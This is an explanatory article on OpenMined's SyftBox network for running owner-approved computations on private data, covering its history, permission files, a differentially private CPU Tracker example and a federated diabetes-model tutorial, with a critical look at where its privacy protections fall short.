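# SyftBox: OpenMined's network for running approved computations on private data

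## What SyftBox is and where it came from

SyftBox is open-source software for running computations on private data that stays with its owner. OpenMined, a non-profit foundation, began developing it in 2024. A person or organisation with private data (the data owner) installs a small program, the client, which sets up a folder called a datasite on the owner's machine and connects it to a network of other datasites. A researcher proposes code to run on the data. If the data owner approves, the client runs the code on the owner's machine and the researcher receives the result. According to OpenMined's *Get started with SyftBox*, SyftBox links datasites the way the internet links websites.

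OpenMined has built two other systems with the same aim as SyftBox. The older PySyft library used servers, and PySyft v2, which followed SyftBox in 2026, uses cloud storage such as Google Drive. The three systems share much of their vocabulary and are easy to confuse.

### The problem with handing over a copy

Outsiders often have good reasons to ask about data they do not hold. A cancer researcher may need another hospital's scans, and an academic may want to know what a company's recommendation algorithm shows to teenagers. Giving them a copy of the data would expose patients' records or the company's trade secrets, and the owner could never be sure of getting it back. *Syft 0.5* (Hall, Jay and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of DukeMTMC, a public dataset for research on tracking people across several cameras. Its publishers withdrew it after a controversy over the use of people's faces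 without permission, but copies and derived datasets stayed freely available online, and academics kept publishing papers that used them.

Licences only partly protect shared data. In *Introduction to Privacy Preserving Machine Learning*, a webinar for OpenMined, Maggio (2024) gave the example of someone looking for mammograms to train a tumour detector. Outsiders could get only part of a collection of 3.4 million scans, and they had to complete paperwork first. Once they had the files, nothing but the licence terms restricted how they used them.

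*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes four problems with sharing information. The copy problem is that whoever receives information controls what happens to it next. The bundling problem is that the information someone needs comes attached to information they do not need. For example, a driver's licence shown as proof of age also gives a name and address. The edit problem is that the holder can alter a record before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. A trusted third party, such as an auditor, can ease these three problems, but the auditor then knows more than anyone else. Somebody has to watch the auditor, which is the recursive oversight problem.

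OpenMined's answer draws on a framework called structured transparency, which OpenMined's creator Andrew Trask and colleagues set out in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). It builds on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, in which privacy means that information flows in ways that fit the context. A patient expects a diagnosis to reach a specialist but not an employer. Structured transparency describes such a flow by five properties:

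- Input privacy: the parties can compute on information without seeing each other's inputs.
- Output privacy: the recipient cannot work backwards from the result to the inputs.
- Input verification: the recipient can check that the inputs are genuine.
- Output verification: the recipient can check that the result came from the agreed computation.
- Flow governance: the parties have settled who may approve the flow or change its rules.

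Input privacy and verification conflict, because the obvious way to check that a medical record is genuine is to look at it. Trask and colleagues acknowledged that verification often reduces privacy in practice, and much of the technology OpenMined uses is meant to weaken that trade-off.

### Sending the code to the data

OpenMined calls the basic arrangement remote data science. As OpenMined's *PySyft* describes it, researchers send their code to where the data resides and get back only the results.

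OpenMined's *FAQs* on PySyft explain that this has to replace two things researchers normally get from looking at data: something to write their code against, and the chance to learn by trying one computation after another. To replace the first, the data owner publishes mock data, an artificial dataset with the same kinds of columns and about as many rows as the real one, but with random values. To replace the second, the researcher tests a script on the mock data and submits it. The owner's staff read the script, run it on the real data if they approve, and release the output. The researcher can then submit another script.

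OpenMined does not rule out any type of query, so the protection depends on the reviewer. Its advice to researchers who suspect errors in the data includes asking for a few suspicious samples, and it is up to the owner to refuse. A reviewer will catch a script that prints patients' names but could more easily miss an average taken over a group of two people.

Review is also slow. OpenMined argues that an organisation could in principle protect its data by checking every script and result by hand, but that this usually costs far too much. It sees privacy-enhancing technologies mostly as a way to do the same job at scale. This is a more modest claim than vendors tend to make, and it explains why human approval remains in every version of the software.

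The researcher has to trust the owner, because the basic arrangement doesn't prove that the owner ran the submitted code unaltered or ran it on the real data. The edit problem therefore remains. For researchers who fear deliberate cheating, OpenMined recommends adding zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

Three other techniques recur in OpenMined's work. Federated learning trains one model on data held in several places. Each holder trains a copy of the model locally and sends only the parameter changes to a coordinator, which combines them.

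Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to a computation, so the result would be almost as likely if any one person's record were missing. Formally, a randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results, Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. A smaller ε means more privacy and a noisier result.

A secure enclave is a hardware-protected environment whose memory the computer's operator cannot read. Two parties can each put a secret into the same enclave, such as a dataset and a piece of research code, without either seeing the other's.

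The techniques protect against different risks. Federated learning keeps the raw data in place, but a finished model can still reveal information about the people in its training data. Hall and colleagues warn that someone who queries a model often enough may be able to infer whether a particular record was in the training set, and they used differential privacy in training to make this harder. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the right combination depends on the budget, how much the two sides trust each other and what the researcher wants to ask.

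### PySyft, from pointers to servers

OpenMined dates from 2017. The code repository for its first major product, *PySyft* (2017), opened on 18 July that year. Trask is executive director, according to OpenMined's *Andrew Trask*. The organisation describes its mission as creating "the public network for non-public information".

In Syft 0.5, which Hall and colleagues described in 2021, the researcher worked with pointers to remote objects. A variable in the researcher's program might stand for a table on the data owner's machine. When the researcher asked for the mean of a column, the library sent that instruction to the owner's machine, which did the calculation and kept the answer in a store under the owner's control. To see the answer, the researcher had to file a request, which the owner approved by hand or through an automatic policy. This method was meant to let people keep writing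 code much as they always had, but it worked only for libraries whose functions Syft's developers had mapped into the system.

Cryptography was a large part of this version. Hall and colleagues demonstrated it on images of handwritten digits, using a neural network split between two parties. The data owner ran the first layers on their own machine, encrypted the intermediate values and sent them to the model owner. The model owner ran the remaining layers under homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Moving more layers to the data owner cut the computation from 4.17 seconds to 97 milliseconds and the encrypted message from 269.86 to 139.6 kilobytes, but it also gave the data owner access to more of the model, which they could steal.

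PySyft had changed considerably by 2024. OpenMined's *Perform data science on data* gives instructions for version 0.8.6, in which the data owner launches a server and the researcher logs in with an email address and a password. Version 0.9 called this server a datasite. OpenMined's *When data sharing is a Problem, PySyft 0.9 is the Solution* explains that visitors to a datasite download answers to questions about files, rather than the files themselves as they would from a website. OpenMined presented version 0.9 as a move beyond PySyft's earlier focus on federated learning.

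Researchers also now submitted a whole analysis as one "code request", which the data owner could read from beginning to end. An outside assessment, *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), compared this design with five requirements for medical research across several centres. PySyft fully met the requirement that data owners control access and computation. It partly met three others, because researchers had to search for datasets manually, code requests had no versioning, and results lost their link to the code that produced them. It failed the fifth, since it does nothing to bring different centres' data into a common format.

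Running such a datasite was a job for an IT department. OpenMined's FAQs describe deployment on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across a cluster of machines. The strictest configuration has two servers, one with mock data that the researcher can access and one with the real data that only the owner can access, and an employee carries code and results between them. Large institutions can manage this, and OpenMined lists Microsoft, Dailymotion and Reddit among the places that used PySyft. But when OpenMined (2024) released version 0.9.1 on 4 September 2024, it warned that the software was not ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help. The warning is preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pysyft*.

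### SyftBox: a folder instead of a server

Work on the alternative had already begun in *syft* (2024), OpenMined's repository for the first version of SyftBox, which was written in Python. The repository dates from 15 August 2024, about three weeks before that PySyft release. The first SyftBox release probably came within the next four months, because on 17 December 2024 Maggio recorded version 0.2.11 of the client connecting to the live network. The exact date is unclear, and none of the seven articles in OpenMined's blog index, *SyftBox*, is a launch announcement.

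OpenMined briefly gave its reason for SyftBox in the description of Maggio's webinar, held the next day. It introduced SyftBox as its latest project, meant to make development with privacy-enhancing technologies "more intuitive and developer-friendly". The burden of running a PySyft server partly explains why that seemed necessary.

The biggest change was to the datasite, which in SyftBox is an ordinary folder. To join the network, a person runs a one-line installation command, chooses where to put the folder, and enters an email address and the code sent to it. The address then identifies the datasite. The client syncs the folder with the rest of the network through a central caching server, subject to the owner's permission files. An individual can do all this on a laptop, and OpenMined's introductory guide describes hypothetical computations across hundreds of people's machines.

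The second change was support for code in languages other than Python. PySyft accepted only Python, apart from an experimental workaround. OpenMined's *SyftBox Glossary* defines a SyftBox app as a folder containing a script named run.sh. That script can start a program in any language the machine supports.

SyftBox is also a lower-level tool than PySyft was. In OpenMined's *Stack Architecture*, it forms the bottom layer, which syncs files, manages datasites and enforces permissions. A separate package, syft-rds, handles private datasets and code submission, and another, syft-flwr, adds federated learning. Someone who installs only SyftBox gets the network without PySyft's full procedure for proposing and reviewing research.

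The lighter design has drawbacks. Files pass through infrastructure that OpenMined runs, as OpenMined's *SyftBox Guides* explain, and participants' email addresses are visible on the network. The client must also go online to sync, so it poorly suits data owners who want the physical separation of PySyft's strictest setting.

OpenMined then rewrote SyftBox in the programming language Go to improve performance. The new repository, OpenMined's *SyftBox* (2025), dates from 8 April 2025. By 4 September, the Go package index listed version 0.8.4, while the Python package, OpenMined's *syftbox*, is at 0.4.0. OpenMined warns users of the Go version that the documentation may not fully match it, so explanations written for the Python version may not describe how the current client behaves. The software's maturity is also hard to judge, because the product page, OpenMined's *SyftBox*, labels it beta,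 but a comparison table in OpenMined's *Google Drive Guides* marks it as production-ready.

That table compares SyftBox with syft-client, the package behind PySyft v2. The syft-client repository, OpenMined's *Syft Client* (2025), dates from 20 August 2025. The newer package replaces the central server with storage that the participants already use, through which they exchange jobs and results as files. OpenMined's *PySyft v2* presents the fact that an organisation needs no new infrastructure as the selling point. Participants no longer depend on OpenMined's servers or show their email addresses to the whole network, but they do depend on Google or another storage provider. Documentation hosted by Mintlify still defines a datasite as a folder on the user's own machine, identified by an email address.

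| System | Period | What a datasite is | How messages travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| PySyft before v2 | From 2017; version 0.9.1 in September 2024 | In version 0.9, a server that the data owner deploys | Between the researcher's Python session and the owner's server; in the strictest setting, an employee carries them across |
| SyftBox | Python version from August 2024, Go version from April 2025 | A folder on the owner's machine, with a light client | As synced files, through a caching server that OpenMined runs |
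| PySyft v2 | Package from August 2025, PySyft v2 in 2026 | A folder on the owner's machine | As files in cloud storage such as Google Drive |

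## How SyftBox runs a computation: the CPU Tracker app

The CPU Tracker is OpenMined's teaching example for SyftBox. It averages the processor load of all participating computers, while each owner shares only a figure with random noise added. The repository for the owners' part, OpenMined's *CPU Tracker Member* (2024), dates from 12 November 2024, so the example belongs to the Python version of SyftBox, and the current Go client may differ in detail.

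In the CPU Tracker app, processor load is a stand-in for more sensitive data, such as medical records. OpenMined's *Federated CPU Tracker* justifies protecting the load figure by citing two attacks, Hertzbleed and PLATYPUS, which recover secrets such as cryptographic keys from a processor's behaviour. But those attacks need much finer measurements of timing and power than a load percentage averaged over several seconds.

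According to OpenMined's *SyftBox Computation Model*, the researcher writes the two apps that the computation needs. Each data owner installs the first, which computes a result from private data and writes it to a shared file. The researcher installs the second, the aggregator, which combines the files.

### On the data owner's machine

Once the client is running, the owner can add the CPU Tracker with a button on its web page or by copying its folder into `apps`. After the first run, the owner's SyftBox folder contains the following:

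```
SyftBox/
├── apps/
│   └── cpu_tracker_member/
│       ├── run.sh
│       ├── main.py
│       └── requirements.txt
└── datasites/
    └── alice@example.org/
        ├── app_data/
        │   └── cpu_tracker/
        │       └── cpu_tracker.json   (average with noise)
        └── private/
            └── cpu_tracker/           (exact average)
```

Every 10 seconds, the client runs the `run.sh` script of each app in the `apps` folder, one after another. OpenMined's *How to* guide to running apps compares this to a cron job, a task that a computer repeats on a schedule. An app that should run only once, or once an hour, has to keep its own record of when it last ran.

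In the CPU Tracker, `run.sh` sets up the Python packages and `main.py` measures the processor load. According to OpenMined's *Privacy-Preserving CPU Tracker*, the program takes 50 readings, a tenth of a second apart, and starts a new batch every 20 seconds. It saves the exact average in the private folder, then computes a second average with random noise and writes that to `cpu_tracker.json`.

The noise comes from a function in diffprivlib, a differential privacy library, with ε set to 0.5 and readings limited to between 0 and 100. Each of the 50 readings counts as one record, so the stated guarantee is that changing any one of them can make a given published figure at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely.

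With those settings, one reading can change the average of 50 readings by at most 100/50 = 2 percentage points. The library draws its noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is this maximum change divided by ε, or 2/0.5 = 4 points. The published figure therefore falls within 3 points of the exact average about half the time and within 12 points about 95% of the time.

### Who may read the file

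When `main.py` creates the folder for the noisy average, it also writes a permission file that lets the aggregator's datasite read the folder. Other participants cannot read it, although OpenMined calls the folder public.

OpenMined's documents describe two formats for permission files. The older one, `syftperm.yaml`, belongs to the Python version. OpenMined's *Syft Permissions* defines four permissions:

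- Read: open a file.
- Create: add a new file.
- Write: change an existing file.
- Admin: edit the permission file itself. Admin includes the other three permissions.

Create and write permissions take effect only for someone who also has read permission. The datasite's owner always has full access, and everyone else has none until a rule grants it.

Each rule combines a user, a path pattern and a list of permissions. The pattern `*.csv` covers the CSV files in one folder, and `**` covers everything in the folder and its subfolders. A user of `*` means everyone. Suppose a folder holds `results.csv`, `patients.csv` and `notes.txt`, and its owner writes two rules:

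```yaml
- path: '*.csv'
  user: '*'
  permissions:
    - read

- path: 'patients.csv'
  user: '*'
  type: disallow
  permissions:
    - read
```

Everyone can read `results.csv`. Only the owner can read `patients.csv`, because later rules override earlier ones and the second rule withdraws the access the first one gave. If the owner swapped the two rules, everyone could read `patients.csv` too. Neither rule covers `notes.txt`, so it stays private.

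The Go version uses the newer format, `syft.pub.yaml`. OpenMined's *SyftBox Protocol* names only this file, and OpenMined's *Security in BioVault*, written for a genomics tool built on SyftBox, sets out the formatting that the SyftBox server requires in it. The Go code also includes the new format's `terminal` setting, for which madhavajay (2025), in *Increasing coverage of ACL / Permissions*, proposed tests. The same policy now looks like this:

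```yaml
rules:
  - pattern: '*.csv'
    access:
      admin: []
      write: []
      read: ['*']
  - pattern: 'patients.csv'
    access:
      admin: []
      write: []
      read: []
```

According to OpenMined's *SyftBox Permissions Guide*, the most specific matching pattern now takes precedence regardless of the order of the rules, so the rule for `patients.csv` overrides the one for `*.csv`. SyftBox applies only the permission file closest to the requested file, not those in the folders above. An owner who locks a folder can therefore accidentally open part of it by leaving a looser permission file in a subfolder. Setting `terminal: true` in the upper file prevents this by making SyftBox ignore any permission files below it.

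OpenMined's documentation is inconsistent about overlapping rules. *Understanding Permission Reasons*, a guide to a helper package called syft-perm, says that permissions from matching rules only add up, and that the most specific pattern decides conflicts. If permissions did add up, everyone could read `patients.csv` in the second example. syft-perm can list each user's access to a file and the reason for it, but an owner with sensitive data would do better to test access from a second account or keep private and public files in separate folders.

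### From three files to one average

The client syncs the noisy average to the researcher through the caching server. According to OpenMined's *Syncing in SyftBox*, the client compares three hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents): one from the last sync, one from the current local file and one from the server's current copy. If only the local hash has changed, the client uploads the file, and if only the server's hash has changed, it downloads the new version. The server keeps a copy, so the owner and the researcher don't need to be online at the same time. The client skips files over 10 megabytes, a limit that the load figure fits within but many machine learning models would exceed.

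OpenMined's *Privacy-Preserving Aggregator* includes the code for the researcher's side. The aggregator reads each participant's `cpu_tracker.json` from its own synced copy of the network, skips figures at least a minute old, and takes the plain mean of the rest. It shows the result and a list of active participants on a web dashboard.

Suppose three owners have exact averages of 20, 40 and 60%. Without noise, the aggregate is (20 + 40 + 60)/3 = 40%. If the noise is +3, −5 and +1, the files contain 23, 35 and 61, and the aggregate is 39.7%. The errors partly cancel, so the average becomes more accurate as more owners join. The standard deviation of the noise is 5.7 points for one owner but less than 0.6 points for the average of 100 owners.

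The researcher, however, receives 23, 35 and 61 as well as the average. OpenMined lists "No exposure of individual peer data" among the aggregator's protections, but this does not hold for whoever runs the aggregator, because its code has to open every owner's file.

The noise does little to hide these individual figures. The guarantee covers a single reading that lasted a fraction of a second, but the owner's overall load depends on all 50 readings. An owner at 20% load is about 5,000 times as likely to produce a published figure of 23 as an owner at 60%. Someone who saves successive figures can estimate the load more precisely. An hour gives 180 figures, and if the load is steady, the error in their mean has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points.

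This doesn't break the formal guarantee, because each batch contains new readings. An app that repeatedly queried a fixed dataset, such as a table of patients, would have a worse problem, because the ε values of separate releases add up. At SyftBox's default of one run every 10 seconds, an app with ε = 0.5 would reach a total of 180 within an hour, too high to give meaningful protection. The researcher has to build a limit on the total into the app, and the owner has to check for it. OpenMined's tutorial suggests adjusting ε for stronger privacy but sets no such limit.

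The average can still reveal an individual owner's CPU load. The printed code sets no minimum number of participants, so if only one owner is active, the "network average" is that owner's figure. A change in membership can also reveal a load. If the third owner's laptop goes to sleep and the average drops from 40% to 30%, anyone watching the dashboard can estimate that owner's load as 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60%, with some error from the noise and any change in the other two loads.

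OpenMined names secure aggregation as a possible addition to the app. This is a family of protocols that let a researcher learn a total without learning its parts. In a simplified version, each pair of owners agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. If the first and second owners agree on 11, the first and third on 30, and the second and third on 7, they send the following:

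- First owner: 20 + 11 + 30 = 61
- Second owner: 40 − 11 + 7 = 36
- Third owner: 60 − 30 − 7 = 23

The total is still 120 and the average 40, but the separate numbers no longer show anyone's load. Real protocols use far larger random numbers and must still work when owners drop out halfway. Secure aggregation would stop the researcher from seeing individual figures, but the average itself could still leak information.

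The researcher has to trust the owners too. OpenMined describes the aggregator as checking that the data is fresh and has proper privacy protections, but the printed code checks only the timestamp. An owner who edited their file to report a load of 1,000% would raise the three owners' average from 40% to 353%. A range check would catch that figure, but not a false report of 90%.

### How an owner approves an app

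Users find and install the CPU Tracker themselves. Researchers can also propose apps to datasite owners through OpenMined's inbox, which is itself an app and is still in beta. According to OpenMined's *How to* guide to sending apps, a researcher copies the app's folder into the `inbox` folder of one datasite, or into a broadcast folder, and the software then sends it to every datasite that has the inbox installed. The owners get a desktop notification and an email.

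Each owner then reads the code and moves the app's folder to `approved` or `rejected`. The `approved` folder is a link to `apps`, so the client starts running the app within seconds. A rejected app is deleted after seven days. If the owner doesn't move the folder, the app does not run.

Approval covers more in SyftBox than in PySyft, where the owner also decides whether to release each output. An approved SyftBox app keeps running as long as it stays in `apps`, and it can publish each result without the owner's further approval. The separate syft-rds package restores the owner's decision about release. In the workflow *RDS* describes, the owner reviews the code, runs it and then shares the results.

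### What an approved app can do

In its introductory guide, OpenMined promises data owners that their data stays where it is, "with no copying, no moving, and no loss of control". This is roughly accurate for the CPU Tracker because its code publishes only a noisy average. In general, though, the promise depends on the owner's review of the app, since SyftBox does not technically prevent an approved app from copying private data into a shared file.

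Permission files do not close this gap, because they control what other participants can reach through the network, while an app runs on the owner's own machine. The CPU Tracker writes its own permission file to give the aggregator access to the noisy average. Another app could use the same few lines to share the private folder with everyone, so the owner has to check both what an app computes and which permissions it sets.

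OpenMined's guides also don't describe a sandbox, a barrier between an app and the rest of the computer. The sample scripts use a Python virtual environment, which keeps one app's packages apart from another's but does not restrict access to files or the internet. OpenMined's *How to* guide to packaging apps mentions containers, which can provide such restrictions, but only as an option for the developer. Unless the owner adds a barrier, an app can presumably read any file the owner's user account can read, including files outside the SyftBox folder, and send it anywhere. Running SyftBox on a separate machine that holds only the study's data would limit what an app could expose.

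The code can also change after the owner has read it. OpenMined's *How to* guide to installing apps recommends cloning them from GitHub for easier updates, but each update needs a new review. The sample packaging script upgrades the app's outside packages every time it runs, so new code can arrive even if the app's own files stay the same. OpenMined tells developers they can specify exact package versions to make results reproducible, which would also reduce this risk.

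Owners can withdraw approval by deleting the app's folder, but that may not stop processes the app has already started. One of OpenMined's sample scripts starts a background process that keeps running after the script finishes, and the owner would have to end it separately.

The main safeguard is that an owner can read all of an app's own code before running it. This works well for the CPU Tracker, which is short, but much less well for a long program with many outside packages or for an owner who cannot read code. SyftBox is simple enough for such owners to install, and its inbox lets a researcher send all of them the same request at once.

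### What the caching server can read

The CPU Tracker writes its noisy average as plain text, so the operator of the caching server can read it. The server checks permissions before it accepts a change, which protects participants from each other but not from the operator. OpenMined says that end-to-end encryption, which would hide the contents from the operator, is in a separate software layer.

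It is less clear whether the exact average also reaches the server. OpenMined says the private folder stays completely isolated from the network. But the folder is inside `datasites`, and according to OpenMined's syncing guide, everything there may be synced unless the owner lists it in an ignore file. The guide's sample ignore file does not include the private folder. An owner can add it, and later versions of syft-rds keep private datasets outside the synced folders.

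*SyftCrypto* describes a package that app developers can use to encrypt messages. Each participant publishes a public key in their datasite, and the sender combines the recipient's key with keys of their own, including a new one for each message. The sender has to switch encryption on, and replies are unencrypted by default. Even when a message is encrypted, the server can see the sender's and recipient's addresses.

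An operator who kept copies of encrypted messages could read all those sent to a recipient by stealing that recipient's long-term key. According to the package's documentation, stolen long-term keys will not expose old messages, but this is true only of the sender's key. The Signal messaging protocol, on which the package is based, reduces the risk with single-use keys for recipients. OpenMined left these out to make the system simpler and faster.

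OpenMined's later library, *syftbox-crypto*, extends end-to-end encryption to file syncing. OpenMined labels it beta and tells users to adopt it at their own risk.

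## Research on data held in several places: the diabetes model and later uses

The CPU Tracker only computes an average. Medical researchers often want something harder, such as a model trained on patient data from several hospitals. The main example of this on SyftBox uses federated learning to train a model that predicts diabetes. Readers build it in OpenMined's three-part tutorial, *Federated Learning in Practice*.

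### The diabetes tutorial

The data comes from the Pima Indians Diabetes Database, a public dataset of measurements such as glucose level, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI). OpenMined divided it at random into partitions and gives one to each of two simulated hospitals, so the partitions resemble each other more than two real hospitals' records probably would. OpenMined says its developers also dropped two columns, filled in missing values that appeared as zeros, and added synthetic cases to balance the numbers of people with and without diabetes.

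Each partition comes in a private and a mock version. The owner registers both under one name, and the researcher can open only the mock version. OpenMined keeps them in separate places:

```
~/.syftbox/private_datasets/           private data, never synced
~/SyftBox/datasites/<email>/public/    mock data, synced to the network
```

The private folder is outside the part of the disk that SyftBox syncs, so a mistake in a permission file cannot expose it. Code the owner has approved can still read it.

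Mock data can also expose patients if the owner makes it carelessly. In part 3, OpenMined suggests it can be a short, noisy version of the private data. But a patient with an unusual combination of values might still be recognisable after a little noise, so generating the mock rows from scratch is safer.

The training then works as follows:

1. The researcher writes the training code and tests it on the mock data.
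2. The researcher submits the code to both owners as a job.
3. Each owner reads the code and, if satisfied, runs it on the private data.
4. The researcher starts the aggregator, which sends both owners the same starting model.
5. Each owner's machine trains the model on its own partition and returns the new parameters.
6. The aggregator averages the two sets of parameters and sends out the result for another round.

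The average gives more weight to owners with more data. If two owners have n₁ and n₂ records and return the values w₁ and w₂ for a parameter, the parameter's new value is (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂)/(n₁ + n₂). For example, if one owner has 300 records and returns 0.20, and the other has 100 records and returns 0.60, the new value is (60 + 60)/400 = 0.30. The tutorial's sample output has four saved models, numbered 0 to 3, which are presumably the starting model and the results of three rounds.

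OpenMined reports no accuracy for these models. The code measures accuracy on each owner's test records but appears to combine the figures incorrectly. It weights each owner by the number of test batches, and all of an owner's test records form a single batch, so a hospital with 1,000 test patients would count the same as one with 50.

A hospital would also want to know whether the shared model beats one trained only on its own patients, and how much worse it performs than one trained on everyone's pooled data. Süwer, Klemm and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net*, using their own FL-Net software and a different diabetes dataset, which covers 101,766 hospital stays at 130 US hospitals. The task was to predict which patients would return within 30 days. They measured performance by the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen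 patient who returned above one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Sites in training | Trained at one site, tested there | Federated, tested at participating sites | Federated, tested at new hospitals | Pooled data, tested at new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.629 | 0.538 | 0.659 |
| 50 | 0.542 | 0.635 | 0.554 | 0.654 |

Federated learning helped the participating sites, but at new hospitals the model did little better than guessing, and pooling the data worked much better. The result comes from one small neural network trained for 10 rounds, so other models might do better. Still, it shows that a successful training run doesn't establish that a model is useful.

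Part 1 of the tutorial runs entirely on one computer. In part 2, the researcher connects to two remote datasites, which takes only a small change to the code. OpenMined runs both datasites and has set them to approve every job automatically. Anyone can download the "private" partitions from the website Hugging Face. The tutorial therefore shows that the software can train a model over the internet, but not whether hospitals would agree to take part or whether their staff would notice harmful code.

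### How syft-flwr connects Flower to SyftBox

The training code uses Flower, a popular open-source library for federated learning. Federated learning systems usually need a constant network connection between the participants and a server. OpenMined's syft-flwr package lets Flower exchange files through SyftBox instead.

An existing Flower project needs few changes. It must load its data from the datasite, and the code for the owners' side must check whether it is running under syft-flwr. A setup command then adds the participants' email addresses to the project's configuration and creates the script that starts the job.

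Each message from the aggregator becomes a `.request` file, and the owner's reply becomes a `.response` file with the same identifier:

```
datasites/do1@example.org/app_data/<app name>/rpc/messages/
├── a1b2c3d4.request     (current model, from the aggregator)
└── a1b2c3d4.response    (updated parameters, from the owner)
```

According to OpenMined, syft-flwr converts the Flower message to bytes and writes the request file. Software on the owner's machine detects the new file, passes the message to the training code and writes the response. The aggregator keeps checking for the response until it arrives.

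OpenMined presents this as a way to train models without everyone being online at once, but by default the aggregator waits only 120 seconds for replies. An owner whose laptop is closed for longer misses the round unless the researcher raises the limit. The example's default settings also let training continue with only one of the two owners, in which case the averaged model is the same as that owner's model.

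OpenMined also says that the files provide an audit trail. But SyftBox deletes messages after a day by default, so a hospital that needs permanent records would have to copy them elsewhere.

SyftBox's 10-megabyte limit on synced files restricts the size of the models owners can train this way. At the usual four bytes per parameter, a single message can hold about 2.5 million parameters. The diabetes network has about 1,600, which take up roughly 6 kilobytes. A large language model has billions, too many to fit in one message.

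### What model updates can reveal

The updates that leave an owner's machine can contain information about patients, as a simple case shows.

Suppose one unit in a network computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where x₁ is a patient's glucose level and x₂ is their BMI. Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how the model's error L changes with that parameter. The gradients are:

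- ∂L/∂w₁ = (∂L/∂z) · x₁
- ∂L/∂w₂ = (∂L/∂z) · x₂
- ∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z

Dividing each of the first two gradients by the third gives the patient's data. If the gradients are 3, 0.6 and 0.02, the glucose level is 3/0.02 = 150 and the BMI is 0.6/0.02 = 30.

This calculation works only when the update comes from a single record. In the diabetes example, each owner's machine goes through its whole partition in batches of 10 before replying, so the update combines the effects of many patients' records and any one record is much harder to reconstruct. An attacker may still be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

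GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* recommends testing for such leaks before releasing a model. It also describes differential privacy and secure aggregation, two protections that participants can apply before sending an update. The tutorial's printed code includes neither, so the researcher receives each hospital's update separately. SyftBox's optional encryption would not prevent this, because the researcher is the intended recipient.

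Owners also have little chance to catch a leak themselves, because the updates from each round go out without another review.

### Other uses listed under SyftBox

The diabetes tutorial accounts for three of the seven articles that OpenMined lists under SyftBox. The other four each describe one use, and none of those uses is a deployment or a pilot.

| Use | Partner | Data | Participants | Result | Status |
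|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal health data | None named | Phone and wearable data from people with Alzheimer's | None | None | Hypothetical example |
| Consumer data | None named | Household energy use and travel | None | None | Hypothetical example |
| London Data Week | University College London (UCL) | Not specified | Not specified | Showed how to link datasets in an enclave | Demonstration |
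| Federated retrieval | None named | Public web sources | Three sources run by OpenMined | Returns an answer, with no measure of quality | Tutorial and online demonstration |

OpenMined's *Advancing Research on Sensitive Personal Health Data with Syft* describes a health example in which each participant's phone would calculate a summary, such as the number of places they visit each day, and share only that. A secure enclave would handle heavier computation, such as looking for changes in someone's speech. OpenMined promises that sensitive data never leaves the individual's control, but in the enclave version an encrypted copy of the recordings would leave the phone, so participants would have to trust the enclave and the code inside it.

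OpenMined's *Mobilizing Sensitive Consumer Data through Syft* applies the same two methods to neighbours who want to cut their energy bills and to communities that want better transport. Each household would share its total daily electricity use and its peak hours instead of hourly readings. Peak hours could still suggest when people are at home.

OpenMined and UCL's Digital Technologies Policy Laboratory organised an event on 10 July 2025 about the National Data Library, a British government plan to make public-sector data easier to use. There, Dave Buckley of OpenMined demonstrated how SyftBox could search for datasets, set different levels of access and run apps across several datasites.

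Buckley also showed how an enclave could link datasets from different organisations. For example, one government department might hold people's incomes and another their health records. An analyst would need to match the two records for each person without seeing the names or numbers used for matching. Panellists encouraged government technologists to try such tools, but OpenMined reports no commitment to use SyftBox. At the same event, a speaker presented OpenSAFELY, a platform that researchers have already used to study NHS records.

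OpenMined's *Tutorial* on federated retrieval explains how to give a language model access to documents that other people hold. Each source converts the user's question and its own documents into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then ranks the documents by cosine distance, which is 1 − (q·d)/(|q||d|) for a question vector q and a document vector d. A smaller distance means a closer match. A coordinator picks the best matches from all the sources and gives them to the language model, which writes an answer.

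The online version searches public data: Hacker News stories, arXiv papers and popular GitHub projects. In the sample code, the coordinator receives the full text of each document it selects and includes it in the prompt, although OpenMined describes the method as combining insights "without ever seeing the raw source". A hospital that used this code for patient notes would be sending the coordinator the notes that best matched the question.

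### PySyft v2 and the census example

PySyft v2 applies the same basic procedure through Google Drive. OpenMined illustrates it with a dataset named "census":

1. The researcher asks to connect to the data owner, who approves the request.
2. The owner registers a private file and a mock file, and gives the researcher access to the mock file.
3. The researcher writes a script, `analysis.py`, and submits it as a job.
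4. The owner approves the job and runs it. Inside the job, the dataset's name points to the private file.
5. The script saves its result, and the owner's software sends it back.

Both sides run a sync command between steps to exchange files through Drive. The example script only counts the characters in the private file, so it demonstrates the procedure without doing real research.

The owner decides whether to return the output. But in the example, the owner turns on sharing in the same command that runs the job, so the result goes out before anyone has checked it. A careful owner would run the job first and share the output only after checking it.

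PySyft v2 keeps much of SyftBox's design, including datasites, `syft.pub.yaml` permission files and `run.sh` scripts. Some commands also keep the old name, such as `delete_syftbox()`.

Each pair of participants exchanges files through shared inbox and outbox folders on Google Drive instead of through OpenMined's central server. The owner's software checks whether the sender may change a file. When syft-flwr sends model updates through Drive, it adds no encryption of its own and relies on Google's security.

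OpenMined's *Zero-Setup Federated Learning* moves the diabetes example to this system. Each participant needs only a Google account and a notebook in Google Colab, a service for running code through the browser. OpenMined says the raw data never leaves the owner's Colab environment. But Colab runs on Google's computers, so a hospital following these steps with real records would first have to upload them to Google.

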